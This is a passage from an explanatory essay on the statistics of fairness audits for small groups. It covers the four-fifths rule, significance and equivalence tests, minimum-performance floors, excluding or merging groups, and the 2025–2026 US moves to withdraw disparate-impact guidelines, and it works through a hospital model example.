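Two articles in the journal *Management Science* analysed the rule's errors in 1979. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* reports that the rule often flags fair procedures and misses many unfair ones. If two groups of 50 applicants both have a true selection rate of 30%, one group's measured rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's in about 45% of samples. With 500 applicants in each group, this happens in about 2% of samples. If the true rates are 30% and 20%, the rule misses the disadvantage in about 30% of samples with 50 applicants per group.

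*Another Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* calculates exact error probabilities for an employer with a fixed number of places to fill. Fixed numbers make the rule even cruder, because hiring one more person from one group means hiring one fewer from another. If a firm hires five people from two equally large groups, the most even split possible is three to two. The ratio is then 0.67, which is below four-fifths, so the firm cannot satisfy the rule.

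Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact*, simulated employers that use two selection steps in a row, such as a test and then an interview. They gave majority and minority applicants identical distributions of scores, so every violation of the 4/5ths rule was a false alarm. With 200 applicants, 12% of them from the minority, false alarms occurred 10% to 35% of the time. Running a significance test after each violation greatly reduced false alarms in moderately sized samples, and they recommend doing so.

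They also describe a simpler check, which recalculates the ratio as if the employer had hired one more minority applicant and one fewer from the majority. A hospital could do something similar. If its model misses three of the small group's eight positives and 20% of the large group's, the ratio of the miss rates is 1.9. With one fewer miss in the small group, the ratio would be 1.25, just inside the usual band.

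Adding a significance test makes the rule less likely to catch real discrimination. Roth and colleagues' smallest pool had 24 minority applicants out of 200. If an employer selected 20 people from that pool and none came from the minority, even the more lenient one-sided form of Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.07, which is not significant at the 5% level. Choosing a different test doesn't solve the problem, since Collins and Morris (2008) compared several significance tests on small samples and found that all of them had low power.

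### Significance tests as a target

A court looks at decisions an employer has already made, but a developer who uses the same test while building a model can choose the data as well as the model. Raghavan and Kim argue that this creates bad incentives. A firm that wants to avoid a significant result can use a smaller dataset. It can also add well-qualified members of a group to the test data, which raises the group's measured selection rate without changing how the model treats real applicants.

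The hospital would benefit greatly from having little data. Suppose the model misses 40% of the small group's positives, and the large group's miss rate is known to be 20%. A significance test would detect the disparity about 97% of the time with 80 positives, but only 17% of the time with eight. Training that penalises only statistically confirmed gaps also creates an incentive to have little data, since fewer records mean a weaker penalty.

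A regulator could collect the test data itself, but Raghavan and Kim doubt this would be practical, because every model needs its own kind of input. A model that scores video interviews can't be tested on questionnaires. They would prefer that audits also check accuracy and calibration within each group, which developers can do because they know the outcomes in their training data. These checks would catch a model that passes by selecting people at random, but they would not help much with small groups, because measuring calibration takes more data than measuring selection rates.

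### The rule's present standing

The federal government is now withdrawing the guidelines. They apply the doctrine of disparate impact, under which an employer can be liable for a neutral practice that disproportionately excludes a group, even without intending to discriminate. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in 1971, and Congress later wrote it into law (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026). In April 2025 an executive order directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority.

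On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. In its view, plaintiffs must show that a specific practice directly caused the unequal outcome and identify an equally effective practice that would reduce the inequality. The employer only has to show that its practice is reasonable, useful or serves a valid business purpose. Plaintiffs from small groups would find their requirements especially hard to meet, since a handful of decisions is rarely enough to show which step of a hiring process caused a gap. The opinion covers the Uniform Guidelines but does not have the force of law, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).

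Other agencies have acted on the same policy. The federal personnel office, OPM, removed the guidelines from its hiring regulations in July 2026. HR Daily Advisor reports that a Labor Department rule, effective October 26, eliminated the department's only regulations that contained them. The EEOC planned to rescind its own version effective January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

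The statute has not changed. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) stresses that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims after a rescission. Employers would still face liability, but without the guidelines' accepted method for proving that a selection test is valid.

### Who bears the error

The hospital can choose from the same defaults as an employer or a regulator. The next table applies five of them to the group with eight positives, assuming the large group's miss rate is exactly 20%. It compares the fair model with an unfair one that misses 40% of the small group's positives.

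| Default | Fair model goes into use | Unfair model goes into use | Who bears the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act only on a proven disparity | 99% | 83% | the small group |
| Deploy only on proven fairness | never | never | everyone whom a good model would have helped |
| Leave out groups with fewer than 30 positives | always | always | the small group |
| Merge the group with four similar ones | 98% | 92% | the small group, if it alone is badly served |
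| Collect more data first | depends on the interim arrangement | depends on the interim arrangement | whoever the interim arrangement serves badly |

Acting only on a proven disparity is almost as permissive as excluding the group, since the unfair model passes five times in six. This default is still better than excluding the group, because it would probably catch a catastrophic failure, such as a miss rate of 70%.

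### Proving that a gap is small

In an ordinary significance test, a shortage of data favours the model. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof, because it assumes that the gap is too large until the data show otherwise. For the hospital, it would go as follows:

1. Before looking at the data, choose the largest acceptable gap, such as 10 points.
2. Test the hypothesis that the small group's miss rate is at least 10 points higher than the large group's.
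3. Test the hypothesis that it is at least 10 points lower.
4. If the data reject both hypotheses at the 5% level, conclude that the gap is within the tolerance.

This amounts to checking whether a 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within the tolerance. A 90% interval is enough, rather than a 95% one, because the true gap can't be both too high and too low, so at most one of the two rejections can be a mistake. Drug regulators use the same logic to check whether a generic medicine matches the original.

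No result from eight positives can pass this test. Even if the model missed nobody, the hospital could not rule out a true miss rate of 30%, because a model with that rate would still catch all eight in 5.8% of samples. With nine positives, catching all nine would rule it out, but a fair model does that only 13% of the time. The model would then fail step 3, since the hospital can't use zero misses to show that the small group's miss rate is above 10%.

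A fair model would need about 270 positives in each group to pass the full test four times in five. A hospital that worries only about harm to the small group could drop step 3 and would then need about 200. Both versions of the test help protect the small group from a bad model, but they can also prevent everyone from benefiting from a good one.

The tolerance also matters more than in an ordinary test. A developer who chose it after seeing the results could make almost any model pass, so step 1 comes before the data.

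### An adequate level for every group

Himmelreich and colleagues propose that auditors could ask whether a model serves each group well enough, rather than whether it serves all groups equally well. Philosophers call this view sufficientarianism. Mittelstadt and colleagues similarly propose minimum rates for every group, to avoid levelling down.

Himmelreich and colleagues support the proposal with three requirements for any measure of intersectional fairness. The first, "minimal justice", is that the standard must not be lower for some groups than for others. Kearns and colleagues' definition fails this requirement because it weights each gap by group size, which allows much worse treatment of small groups. Another requirement, "consistent conceptualization", is that a measure must apply one idea of fairness to everybody. Molina and Loiseau's definition fails this one because it requires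 equality but exempts a small share of cases.

The remaining requirement is "incentive compatibility", which means that a measure should not reward developers for collecting less data or for making predictions they know to be wrong. Suppose a model is right about 15% of a small group and 85% of people overall. If the group makes up 1% of the data, its weighted gap under Kearns and colleagues' definition is 0.7 × 0.01, or 0.007. If the developer collects more data and the group's share rises to 20%, the weighted gap becomes 0.14 (Himmelreich and colleagues print 0.014 by mistake). A developer with a tolerance of 0.01 would go from passing to failing even though the model had not changed.

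A floor on performance avoids that problem because it doesn't depend on a group's share of the data. It also doesn't reward levelling down, and it takes less data than a test of equality. If the model's true sensitivity is 80%, the hospital needs about 120 positives in the small group for a four-in-five chance of showing that sensitivity is above 70%. It needs no extra data from the large group, because the test doesn't use that group's rate.

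With only eight positives, the hospital could prove a much lower minimum sensitivity. If the model misses at most one of the eight, an exact test at the 5% level shows that its sensitivity is above 50%. The fair model would pass this test about half the time. A 50% minimum is probably too low for a dangerous condition, but the hospital would know what its data can support.

Himmelreich and colleagues also turn their optimist's and pessimist's tests into scores. The optimist's score is the highest floor that the data do not rule out for any group, and the pessimist's is the highest floor that the data establish for every group. Suppose the model misses 40 of the large group's 200 positives and two of the small group's eight. Their simple formula gives a sensitivity range of 75% to 85% for the large group and 50% to 100% for the small one. The optimist's score is therefore 85%, set by the large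 group, and the pessimist's is 50%, set by the small one.

This example points to a weakness in how Himmelreich and colleagues apply minimal justice. Both scores use the same floor for every group, but the optimist's test protects small groups far less. With a floor of 70%, a model that catches only half of a group's positives would pass about 64% of the time in the small group and almost never in the large one. They acknowledge that a model can perform far below the level certified by the optimist's test.

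They also concede that the optimist's test could encourage developers to "look the other way", since more data might reveal a failure. When they trained models on growing shares of 18 public datasets, both scores tended to rise with more data, which they take as a sign that the incentive is not perverse. But the extra data also improved the models in that experiment. Once a model is finished, only the pessimist's test gives its owner a reason to keep testing. If the hospital enlarged the test set for a finished model with a true sensitivity of 80%, so that the small group had 80 positives instead of eight, the optimist's upper limit would fall from about 100% to 87%, while the pessimist's lower limit would rise from about 57% to 73%.

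Adequacy is itself open to objections. A model that catches 99% of one group's positives and 71% of another's would meet a 70% floor, but many people would call it unfair. Somebody also has to choose the floor, and a developer will prefer a low one. If the condition is harder to detect in one group, there might be no available model that reaches a high floor for that group, and the requirement would then block the model for everyone.

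Himmelreich and colleagues use accuracy for simplicity, but for a rare condition the hospital would have to set the floor on sensitivity and also limit the number of alarms.

### Leaving groups out and merging them

As Raghavan and Kim note, New York City requires an audit of hiring algorithms before employers use them. The city's rules let the auditor leave out any category with less than 2% of the data. This keeps ratios based on a few applicants out of the published results, but a group's share of the data is a poor guide to whether an auditor can test it. The hospital's small group has exactly 2% of the records, so it would stay in, even though eight positives are too few to compare miss rates. In a dataset of 20 million people with the same base rate, the auditor could drop a group with 1.9% of the records despite its 7,600 positives.

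A percentage cut-off is even less suitable for intersectional groups. If the hospital divided its patients into 120 cells of equal size, each would have 0.8% of the records. An auditor who followed the 2% rule could then leave out every patient.

A better cut-off would be a minimum number of positives when testing miss rates, and a minimum number of people when testing selection rates. Even with a better cut-off, excluding small groups gives developers a reason to keep a group small or to stop recording who belongs to it. Auditors should therefore list any excluded group as untested and print its raw counts, so that nobody mistakes the exclusion for a pass.

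Merging keeps everyone in the audit, but it helps only when the merged groups have the same problem. Suppose the hospital combines the small group with four others that also have eight positives each. A significance test on the 40 positives flags the model if it misses at least 14. If the true miss rate is 40% in all five groups, the test detects the problem 79% of the time, compared with 17% for one group alone. If only one of the five has a miss rate of 40%, the merged test detects the problem 8% of the time, less often than testing that group separately.

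The hospital should therefore merge small groups only if it expects the model to fail for the same reason in each, for example because their members speak the same language or attend the same clinic. It also has to choose which groups to merge before it sees the results, or it could hide a bad result by merging it with good ones.

### Collecting more data, and what to do in the meantime

Only more data reduces the uncertainty itself. The guidelines suggest collecting data over a longer period or using results from elsewhere, and either would suit the hospital. To reach the 120 positives needed for a floor of 70%, it would have to collect 15 times as many records as it has now, or combine its counts with those of 14 similar hospitals.

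Legal pressure on US employers to keep such data is weakening. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC has proposed to stop requiring employers to keep records for analysing selection by race, sex and ethnicity. In December 2026 the commission voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report the race and sex of their workers each year, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The commission's chair, Andrea Lucas, argues that employers have misused the figures and that investigators can still subpoena them. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the change, says it will make discrimination harder to prove. The reports cover employees, not applicants, so they could not be used to calculate selection rates, but they helped investigators decide where to look.

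While the hospital collects data, it has to use either the new model or its current procedure. Suppose the current procedure misses 30% of positives in every group, and the new model would miss 40% in the small group and 20% in all the others. By the time the small group had 120 positives, the hospital would have seen 6,000 in all. If it used the new model throughout, it would miss 12 more patients in the small group and 588 fewer in the other groups than with the current procedure.

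The hospital should use the model if its goal is to minimize the total number of missed patients. But the small group would be the only one made worse off, and nobody would know this at the start. Someone who gives priority to groups that are already badly served could reasonably keep the current procedure for everyone, or just for the small group if the law allows different procedures for different groups.

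The hospital could also use the model provisionally and set a date to review it. If the hospital ran one test when the small group reached 40 positives, it would have a 79% chance of detecting a miss rate of 40%. By then the model would have missed about four more of the group's patients than the current procedure would have. To find the patients the model missed, the hospital would have to follow up unflagged patients or check a random sample of them.
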